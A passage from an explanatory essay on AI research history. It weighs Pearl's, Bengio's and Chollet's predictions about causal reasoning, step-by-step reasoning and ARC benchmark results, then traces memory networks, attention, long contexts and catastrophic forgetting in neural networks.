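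The same group tested whether models could work out which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. Seventeen language models did little better than guessing. Further training raised their scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, as one would expect if the models were repeating patterns from their training text without reasoning about them. In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did much better on this test than earlier models.

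Models still have particular trouble with counterfactual questions. Also in 2025, Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues wrote short computer programs with a hidden value and asked models what the output would have been if one input had been different. To answer, a model has to infer the hidden value from what actually happened, then work out what the program would produce with the changed input. Accuracy was 25 to 40 percent lower than on questions that only required predicting the effect of a change, even for OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both leading models at the time.

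Vashishtha's team then trained smaller models on problems of this kind. Models trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models got better at similar programs but worse at counterfactual math word problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved on both. Adding reinforcement learning to text prediction could therefore remove at least part of the weakness without a built-in causal model.

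### Learning by experiment

Systems that can act can also get around the theorem by running experiments. Pearl agreed that reinforcement learning gives a machine data about interventions, and told Mackenzie that this put it at "level one and three-fourths". But he argued that such a system learns only about actions it has tried, and can't work out the effect of a new action, or of two actions together, without a causal model. In 2018 he had given the example of a cigarette ban, which no one has tried but whose consequences people can imagine.

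This claim is too strong if taken literally. AlphaGo Zero constantly judged moves in positions it had never seen, and it did so better than any person. But all those moves followed the same fixed rules. Banning cigarettes would change how people behave, and there is no set of similar bans that a machine could learn from by practice alone.

A network can also learn how to experiment without doing any experiments during training. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to imitate an expert in a simple simulated world where some variables affected others. The expert first changed the variables to see what happened, then used the results to reach a goal. When the network could act for itself, it applied the same strategy to find and use causal links that had never occurred in its training data.

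Lampinen's team also found that a language model trained only to predict text could pick up such a strategy from a few examples in its prompt, provided the examples included explanations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network, though passive, was given data on someone else's interventions.

Current models are fairly good at drawing conclusions from experiments but less good at choosing which experiments to run. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compared people and language models on a task where they could test any objects they liked to find out which ones activated a machine. In some versions one of the right objects was enough, and in others the machine needed several at once. Some of the leading models came close to human accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently. Both people and models found it harder to identify causes that only worked in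 combination.

### How much of Pearl's argument survives

Pearl has since proposed a stricter test. He told Peterman that researchers should give a model raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, let it choose experiments, and see whether it can act as an automated scientist. He thought language models couldn't do this without access to articles from the internet. He pointed out that babies, without having read anything, learn which toys make a noise by playing with them.

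This is a good test of whether a machine can discover causes from scratch, but too strict a test of whether it can reason about them. Few human scientists would get far without books either, and Pearl had told Mackenzie that people learn a lot of causal information from them. In 2018 he had told Quanta Magazine that he wanted something less demanding, a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer an open question. The automated research system that developed the leading BabyLM entry of September 2026 comes fairly close to this within a narrow field.

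Pearl also had a more general reason for wanting causal models. He compared deep learning to the astronomers of Babylon, who predicted the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals but had no model of how it worked. The Greeks' model was wildly wrong in places, but it led Eratosthenes to measure the size of the Earth. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without finding a sensible law of gravity is a modern example of the Babylonian approach.

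A 2024 theorem supports him on this point. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of DeepMind proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A system that only fitted curves to past observations would fail when conditions changed enough. But the theorem does not establish how the agent gets its model, which could come from training.

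Pearl was therefore right that observations alone are not enough, however many there are, and probably right that general AI needs causal knowledge. But he was wrong about where machines would get it. In 2018 he expected people to program models of reality into machines within about ten years, and machines to propose their own models only later. Instead, language models got much of their causal knowledge from text that people had written for each other.

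## Deliberate reasoning and unfamiliar problems

Yoshua Bengio agreed with Pearl that machines needed causal knowledge, but he expected neural networks to learn it. In a keynote at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in December 2019, five months before GPT-3, he listed causality as one of several things that deep learning still lacked. A month earlier, Chollet had published a set of puzzles that no existing deep learning system could handle. Bengio and Chollet both thought that networks were good at tasks people do without thinking but poor at problems that require thought, especially unfamiliar ones.

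### Bengio's plan for slow thinking

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, conscious and step-by-step. People use System 1 to recognise a face and System 2 to plan a route through a strange town. Bengio (2019), in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, classed the deep learning of the time as System 1. He thought it was not enough to grow datasets, models and computers, or to "just get a bigger brain", because networks still needed too many examples and human labels, and still made stupid errors.

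A driver trapped in a car can think of breaking the window with the headrest without ever having seen anyone do it. Bengio wanted networks to recombine what they knew in this way, even when the combination had zero probability in the training data. He proposed these ingredients:

- attention that selects a few things at a time, so that a conscious thought is a small part of a much larger unconscious state
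- an assumption that each fact depends directly on only a few others, as when knowing that someone dropped a ball is enough to predict that it will hit the ground
- variables that stand for causes, such as agents, their intentions and the objects they control
- meta-learning, in which a network trains on adapting to changed conditions
- separate modules that seldom interact and can combine in new ways

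Meta-learning could also help a network discover causes. Suppose altitude affects temperature, and each has ten possible values. A network that correctly treats altitude as the cause stores the probability of each altitude (nine independent numbers) and of each temperature at a given altitude (90 more). If new data comes from a more mountainous country, only the first nine numbers change. A network that treats temperature as the cause stores the probability of each temperature and of each altitude at a given temperature, and in general all 99 numbers change. The first network needs fewer examples to adapt, so the speed of adaptation is a clue to which variable is the cause.

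Bengio stood between Marcus and the believers in scale. He wanted variables and reusable pieces of knowledge, as symbolic AI had, but he wanted networks to learn them. In the keynote's abstract, he made a good guess about the tools that were making this possible, naming attention and progress in deep reinforcement learning.

In a July 2021 lecture, after GPT-3's release, Bengio still listed generalisation beyond the training data as missing from machine learning, and added that humans do "a lot better!!!" (*From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio, 2021).

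### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to the way researchers measured progress. He argued that skill at a task such as chess says little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

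intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

If two beginners with the same background reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has shown more intelligence.

To measure this, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its matching output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with three tries to get every cell right. In one puzzle, the input contains a red obstacle and the start of a diagonal line. The examples show the line continuing until it touches the obstacle and then bouncing off, and the solver has to draw the rest of its path.

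The puzzles require no language or schooling. They assume only a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considered close to innate in people. Every puzzle has a different rule, and he kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. Two people who later tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the test.

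Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no existing machine learning technique could approach ARC, "including Deep Learning". He recommended program synthesis, which means searching for a program that turns every example input into its output:

1. Write a small programming language whose basic operations include the innate knowledge, such as "find the objects" or "reflect this shape".
2. Combine the operations into candidate programs, and keep those that reproduce all the examples.
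3. Rank the survivors, for instance by simplicity.
4. Run the best three on the new input.

Program search is appealing because each candidate program can be checked against the examples, and a short one that reproduces them has a decent chance of being the intended rule. By contrast, three examples are far too few to determine the millions of weights in a network that starts from scratch. The difficulty is the size of the search. With 50 basic operations, there are about 300 million sequences of five and about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten, so the solver needs a good way to choose which ones to try.

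Chollet thought that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1970s hope that progress in chess would bring progress in general intelligence.

### From prompts to trained reasoning

The first big improvement in step-by-step reasoning came from changing the prompts given to existing models. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight solved school mathematics problems in the prompt of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. When the solutions included intermediate steps, PaLM wrote out its own steps, and its score rose from 18 to 57 percent. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from a version of GPT-3 just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

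This works because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can't fit a calculation that needs more than 96 sequential steps into one prediction. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model runs all 96 layers again to produce the next token. Wei's team found that the method helped only models of about 100 billion parameters or more. Scale was therefore necessary, but researchers had underestimated what large models could already do until someone thought of the right prompt.

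In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own for R1. The central loop is short:

1. Start with a language model trained to predict text.
2. Give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests.
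3. Have it write a group of attempts, for example 16, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
4. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. Compare each reward with the group: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation.
6. Change the weights so that every token in the better attempts becomes more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. Then repeat with new problems.

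If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody marks the reasoning itself, but attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were right more often. Training therefore made these habits more common, and the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The first version trained this way improved from 15.6 to 71 percent accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

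If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on text prediction to first produce a model that is sometimes right. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it. They concluded that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That may have been true of the models they tested, but it is harder to believe of the systems that proved famous conjectures a year later.

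Bengio's forecast was fairly accurate. Reasoning models combine the two tools he had named, attention and reinforcement learning. They produce their reasoning as a sequence of words, which is close to his picture of a conscious thought as a small selection from a large hidden state. He was right that deep learning could learn System 2 tasks and that a bigger network trained in the old way would not be enough. But R1 uses a transformer, so the modules and causal variables he had proposed as new structure turned out to be unnecessary for these tasks.

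### Seven years of ARC scores

Program search at first did better than language models on ARC. In 2020, a search over programs in a hand-written language won the first ARC contest with a score of about 20 percent, while GPT-3 scored zero. By 2024, after a great deal of scaling, OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5 percent.

OpenAI followed o1 with o3 in December 2024. Chollet called its result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). The table shows the scores from that result onward, through two harder versions of the test.

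| Test | System | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, small budget | Dec 2024 | 75.7% | about $17 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, large budget | Dec 2024 | 87.5% | about $2,900 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest winner | Nov 2025 | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest winner | Dec 2026 | 91.25% | – |
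| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | Mar 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | Sept 2026 | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | Sept 2026 | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | Dec 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | Dec 2026 | 100% | – |

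The costs for o3 are estimates. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives $6,677 for 400 public puzzles on the smaller budget. The large budget used about 172 times as much computation, with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Later estimates put the cost of the large budget about ten times higher than these figures imply, at nearly $30,000 for a puzzle that a child can often do in minutes. This was inefficient by Chollet's own definition, but in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* he wrote that brute force could not explain the result and called it "a genuine breakthrough".

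ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, each solved by at least two members of the public. Early tests had suggested that o3 might score below 30 percent on it, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3 percent. By the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, but thought general AI still needed new ideas.

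Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard within the contest's limit of 12 hours on four modest graphics chips, or about 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the 240 puzzles.

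ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no stated rules or goal. To win, a player has to find out what the buttons do and guess what counts as winning. The score compares the player's number of moves with that of people playing for the first time, so pressing buttons at random earns little. Leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

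### Was it program search?

Chollet described o3 as performing "deep learning-guided program search". He counted each chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language, and thought the model searched many chains for one that worked. On this reading, o3 was a version of what he had recommended in 2019.

Calling a paragraph of reasoning a "program" stretches the word, because the paragraph doesn't run on a computer and nobody can check it against the examples the way Chollet's method requires. Chollet was also guessing about how o3 worked internally. DeepSeek's team tried adding an explicit search to R1's training, could not make it work well, and got long reasoning without it.

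The later results support Chollet much better, because the systems wrote actual programs. Frieder's agents, built on an open language model, write a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, test it and revise it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in its notes without such a system. It wrote a game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening, much like the special-purpose language that Chollet had expected people to design.

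Chollet was wrong about where the skill would come from. In 2019 he wanted designers to hard-code innate knowledge about objects and numbers. Case and Danger tested something close to that in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using a program search with no neural network. It was cheap, at $0.000035 per puzzle, but scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below 91 percent. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 percent. The best systems instead rely on networks that learned to write code. In 2017 Chollet had thought deep learning could not do this for ordinary software.

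The ARC results are less clear as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. He wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but o3's training included the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and in 2025 ARC's organisers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering without having been told it. Training on thousands of similar puzzles gives a model skill at them, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related puzzles.

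Scale isn't the whole explanation either. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost.

### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that deep learning systems can reason about unfamiliar problems comes from mathematics, where they have solved some problems that had no known solution to copy. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning. A program can check numerical answers and the proof assistant Lean can check proofs, so developers can supply rewards for millions of attempts without paying people to mark them.

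Language models improved quickly at competition mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned perfect scores.

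By the summer of 2026, models were solving open problems as well as olympiad problems, which have short solutions that their setters already know. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines that stay as connected as before when any one line is removed. It states that in every such network, some collection of closed loops covers each line exactly twice.

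The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, is much more famous. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers. Apart from a known set at the negative even numbers, every value of s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard smooth formula gets this count right to within about 1.1 million. It gives a similar guarantee however far one counts.

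The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week. Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

No one could have memorised this proof, so it is a serious problem for any claim that networks can only handle cases close to their training examples. A defender could point out that each step resembles steps in existing mathematics, but the same is true of most human proofs. Bengio's trapped driver also started with familiar knowledge, about headrests and windows.

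### Uneven results

The model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture was at first very bad at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the test set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The score tripled when OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that condensed it when it became too long.

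The same difference accounts for GPT-6 Astra's two results in September. Astra scored 62.7 percent even with the standard set-up, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's verified score in July. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in attributing the higher result to the surrounding software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks software built for the benchmark should not count but general settings open to every customer should.

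The gap is still large in the newest models. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only whatever notes it writes. With this set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops from 100 to 70.3 percent, and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 97.5 to 49.8 percent. People playing the same games can remember their last move without being given a way to do so.

ARC's organisers now see invention as the main gap, meaning creating new ideas rather than using known ones. They plan to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The Riemann proof may already show some invention, depending on how many of its ideas were Claude's.

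## Separate memory for neural networks

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers at Facebook and DeepMind argued that neural networks needed a memory, separate from their weights, that they could write to and read from. GPT-6.2 Astra's notes play a similar role when it plays ARC's games in the standard set-up, where they are its only memory of earlier moves.

### One state for everything

A recurrent network's running summary is a list of numbers called the state. Its length is the same after five words as after 5,000, so everything the network has read must share the same space. Weston, Chopra and Bordes wrote in *Memory Networks* (2014) that this memory was typically too small and too poorly separated to keep facts accurately. Recurrent networks even had trouble repeating a sequence they had just read.

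Long sentences caused the same problem in translation. In a standard system, one network encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network produced the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave such a system a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The French translation began well but ended with a phrase meaning "based on his state of health".

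A longer state lets a network store more, but the number of weights grows with the square of the state's length. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, pointed out that ordinary computers avoid this problem by keeping memory separate from the processor. A computer can gain memory without a new processor, and a program can apply the same steps to whatever is stored at an address, which is what Marcus meant by working with variables.

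### Reading from a memory bank

The first memory networks stored each sentence of a story in its own slot. In one story, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. When asked where the milk is, the network first finds "Joe left the milk", the sentence that best matches the question. It then searches again using both the question and that sentence, finds "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office".

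This network needed training data in which the supporting sentences were labelled. Picking the single best slot gives backpropagation nothing to work with, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged. The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) described the same month, solved this with "blurry" reads that take a little from every slot. For a query k and memory rows M(1) to M(N), the read r is

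w(i) = exp(β × similarity of k and M(i)) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all rows)

r = w(1) × M(1) + … + w(N) × M(N)

The first line is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The network also sets β, which controls how sharply the read focuses.

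Suppose the first two numbers in each row stand for an object and the third for a place, with 1 for the office and −1 for the garden. The query (1, 0, 0) stands for the milk and leaves the place blank. With β = 5, the weights are:

| Memory row | Meaning | Similarity to the query | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Milk, office | 0.71 | 0.971 |
| (0, 1, −1) | Ball, garden | 0 | 0.028 |
| (−1, 0, −1) | Apple, garden | −0.71 | 0.001 |

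The weighted sum of the rows is about (0.97, 0.03, 0.94). Its third number is close to 1, so the milk is in the office. With β = 1 the weights would be much more even, and the third number would be only 0.15. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can compute how to change the query to get a better answer. When the network writes, it partly erases each row and adds new numbers, both in proportion to the row's weight.

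The Neural Turing Machine learned to copy random sequences of up to 20 items. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, and one of 120 with a single serious error, a duplicated item that pushed the rest back by one place. An LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network, began to fail soon after 20. This was a small counterexample to the view that networks can't extrapolate. But when the task was to repeat a sequence a given number of times, the Neural Turing Machine couldn't keep count beyond the ten repetitions used in training.

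In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a memory network without labels showing which sentences supported each answer. The network read a weighted average of its memory entries. With 10,000 training questions of each type, it got 4.2 percent of answers wrong, compared with 3.2 percent for the version trained with the labels.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer

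DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), described in the 2016 paper, improved on the Neural Turing Machine because it kept track of the order in which it had filled its memory slots and could free slots it no longer needed.

The first test was bAbI, a set of 20 types of artificial question much like the one about the milk. A single DNC trained on all 20 types had an error rate of 3.8 percent, about half the previous best of 7.5 percent. But the 3.8 percent came from the best of 20 training runs, and the average across runs was about 17 percent.

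For the second test, the team trained the DNC on random networks of points and then gave it part of the London Underground map as a list of 84 connections. When given a starting station and the line to take at each step, it named the stations along seven-step routes with 98.8 percent accuracy. It found the shortest route between stations four steps apart 55.3 percent of the time. After almost two million examples, the best LSTM reached 37 percent accuracy on the easiest version of the route-following task.

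The third test was a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. The DNC was given several goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and only then told which one to carry out. It completed all the training lessons, which no LSTM did in 20 runs. The researchers could also predict its first move from the contents of its memory with 89 percent accuracy, long before it moved, so it seems to have stored a plan along with the goal.

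Graves and colleagues concluded that the differentiable neural computer could solve tasks "inaccessible to neural networks without external read–write memory". Marcus cited their work in 2018 as a step towards hybrid systems.

### Why memory banks did not scale

These systems were hard to train. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their network failed badly with some random starting weights, so they trained it ten times and kept the best run. The DNC needed training examples that gradually got harder for every task except bAbI. As late as 2021, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* noted that researchers had used the Neural Turing Machine only on simple datasets and that it had "slow and unstable convergence".

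They were also hard to enlarge. A blurry read touches every slot, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the size of the memory, as *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) pointed out. The DNC's designers thought real-world data would need thousands or millions of slots, but their experiments used at most 512. And because each step depends on what the network wrote in earlier steps, a graphics chip can't process a whole passage at once.

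### Attention as a memory

Bahdanau and colleagues published a simpler remedy in September 2014, a month before the Neural Turing Machine. Their translation system kept a separate list of numbers for every source word and read a weighted average of these lists before writing each word of the translation. This method, which they called attention, raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, from 17.8 to 26.8. Quality also no longer dropped on sentences of 50 words or more.

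Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention. Their transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query for searching, a key for other tokens' queries to match, and a value to pass on when they do. With these stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Each key contains d numbers. Longer keys tend to give larger scores, and without the division by √d, the softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token, leaving almost no gradient to learn from.

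This is the same kind of read as in the milk example. If the first two numbers of each row are its key, the third is its value, and the query is (5, 0), the scores are 5, 0 and −5. Dividing them by √2 gives 3.54, 0 and −3.54, which are the earlier similarities multiplied by β = 5. The weights are therefore the same, and the answer is again 0.94. Vaswani and colleagues used the phrase "memory keys and values" and cited Sukhbaatar's network as a forerunner.

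The main difference is that a DNC has to learn where to write and what to erase, while a transformer adds a key and a value for every token in view and never edits them. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) describe this in *Titans* as a growing memory without compression. A transformer has no writing policy to learn, and training can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. But it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

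The prediction that networks needed a better memory was right, though the memory took a different form. Scale alone did not remove the weakness, because attention was a new design, and GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt only because attention gave it access to them. But the DNC's designers were wrong if they thought a network would need a separate store with learned writing and erasing. They also don't deserve all the credit for the solution, since attention came from work on translation. Today's reasoning models are closer to what the designers had in mind, because they select what to add to their own memory when they write down intermediate results.

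### Longer contexts

A transformer's context is the text it can process at once. GPT-3's context was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens in 2024, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also offered models with million-token contexts.

Models have not always used long contexts well. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions with 20 documents each, one of which contained the answer. The model was right 76 percent of the time when that document came first and 54 percent when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no documents. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models on questions that shared almost no words with the relevant sentence. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 percent on short texts to 70 percent at 32,000 tokens.

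In 2024 Yuri Kuratov and colleagues reused bAbI, a test earlier given to the DNC. They scattered the facts from its questions through long stretches of books, and found that popular models effectively used only 10 to 20 percent of their contexts. All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which depended on keeping its reasoning from earlier moves, suggests that the best models now use a long history much better.

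### Documents and notes

Retrieval lets a model use far more text than fits in its context. A program turns each passage of a collection into a vector, finds the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. This is quite similar to the original memory network, which also stored text in slots and picked the best matches. One advantage is that the stored text is easy to update. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) describes adding new facts to the memory without retraining the network.

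Patrick Lewis and colleagues published a well-known version of retrieval in May 2020, days before GPT-3. Their system scored 68 percent on TriviaQA, about three points below GPT-3's best result, with 626 million trained parameters, about 1/280 as many as GPT-3. It also needed an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A separate memory could therefore replace much of the scale used to recall facts.

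Agents also write notes to files and read them later. They have to do this on large projects. The first version of the Riemann proof, for example, was 17 million lines long and would not have fitted even in a context of ten million tokens. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that removing outdated material from an agent's context improved its results on an internal test by 29 percent, and that adding a file for notes raised the improvement to 39 percent.

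Notes are the closest widely used equivalent of the DNC's memory, since the model itself writes, changes and deletes them. But they are ordinary text outside the network, and backpropagation does not pass through them. They also appear to lose information, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored much lower with notes alone.

### Learned memory modules

Some researchers are still trying to build a better memory into the network. In Titans, a Google design, the memory is itself a small neural network, whose weights M change as the model reads (a limited form of learning after deployment). At each token x, the update is

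S = η × (previous S) − θ × (gradient of the memory's error on x)

new M = (1 − α) × M + S

A large gradient means the memory predicted the token's value badly from its key, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The first term of S carries some of the surprise over to later tokens, and α makes old contents fade. The model sets η, θ and α itself as it processes the text.

With 760 million parameters, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5 percent on eight language tests, compared with 48.6 percent for an ordinary transformer. Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens, and that a small version trained for Kuratov's test beat GPT-4, which had no such training. They did not release their code at first. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design and found that the memory consistently helped, but the whole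 system did not always beat older ones. When they froze the rest of the network, the memory learned nothing useful. They had the resources to test only short sequences, so their study was a weak test of a design meant for millions of tokens.

A successor, *ATLAS* (2025), kept its accuracy above 80 percent at ten million tokens, where the accuracy of Titans dropped. Later results have been mixed. The networks in *State Space Attention* (2026) learned which earlier pieces of text to keep in view. They worked well at their training length of about 2,000 tokens, but at 8,000 the loss of the basic version rose from about 2.7 to 4.3. A plain transformer limited to 576 tokens stayed at 2.7, so the old text that the networks kept was making their predictions worse. It is unclear how well such modules would work in the largest models, since these networks had only about 400 million parameters and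 the model to which *Titan-Llama* (2026) added its memory had a billion.

Separate memory for fixed knowledge has progressed further. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) reports that a 410-million-parameter model with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's Engram, introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored vector in a large table. As the table grew, the loss fell along a power law with no extra computation per token. According to *NGM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table. Unlike the DNC's memory, these stores are filled during training, and the model cannot write to them while processing text.

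## Learning new things without forgetting old ones

People learn all their lives, but a language model's weights normally stop changing when its developers finish training it. Continual learning means learning from a stream of new tasks or facts while keeping earlier knowledge. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, called the lack of algorithms for it "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". A year later, Marcus complained that deep learning presumes a stable world, which is much the same weakness, since a changing world always has new things to learn.

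### How a second task overwrites the first

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task abruptly destroys a network's ability to do an old one. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 0), and training on it ends with the weights (1, 0). Task B is to output 0 when the inputs are (1, 1). The network initially outputs 1 for B, so gradient descent lowers both weights, and by the same amount because both inputs are 1. It stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the output for B is correct but the output for A has fallen to 0.5.

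The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training on B did not find them because the error on B contains no information about A. Mixing examples of both tasks would have avoided the problem, and this is how developers normally train networks.

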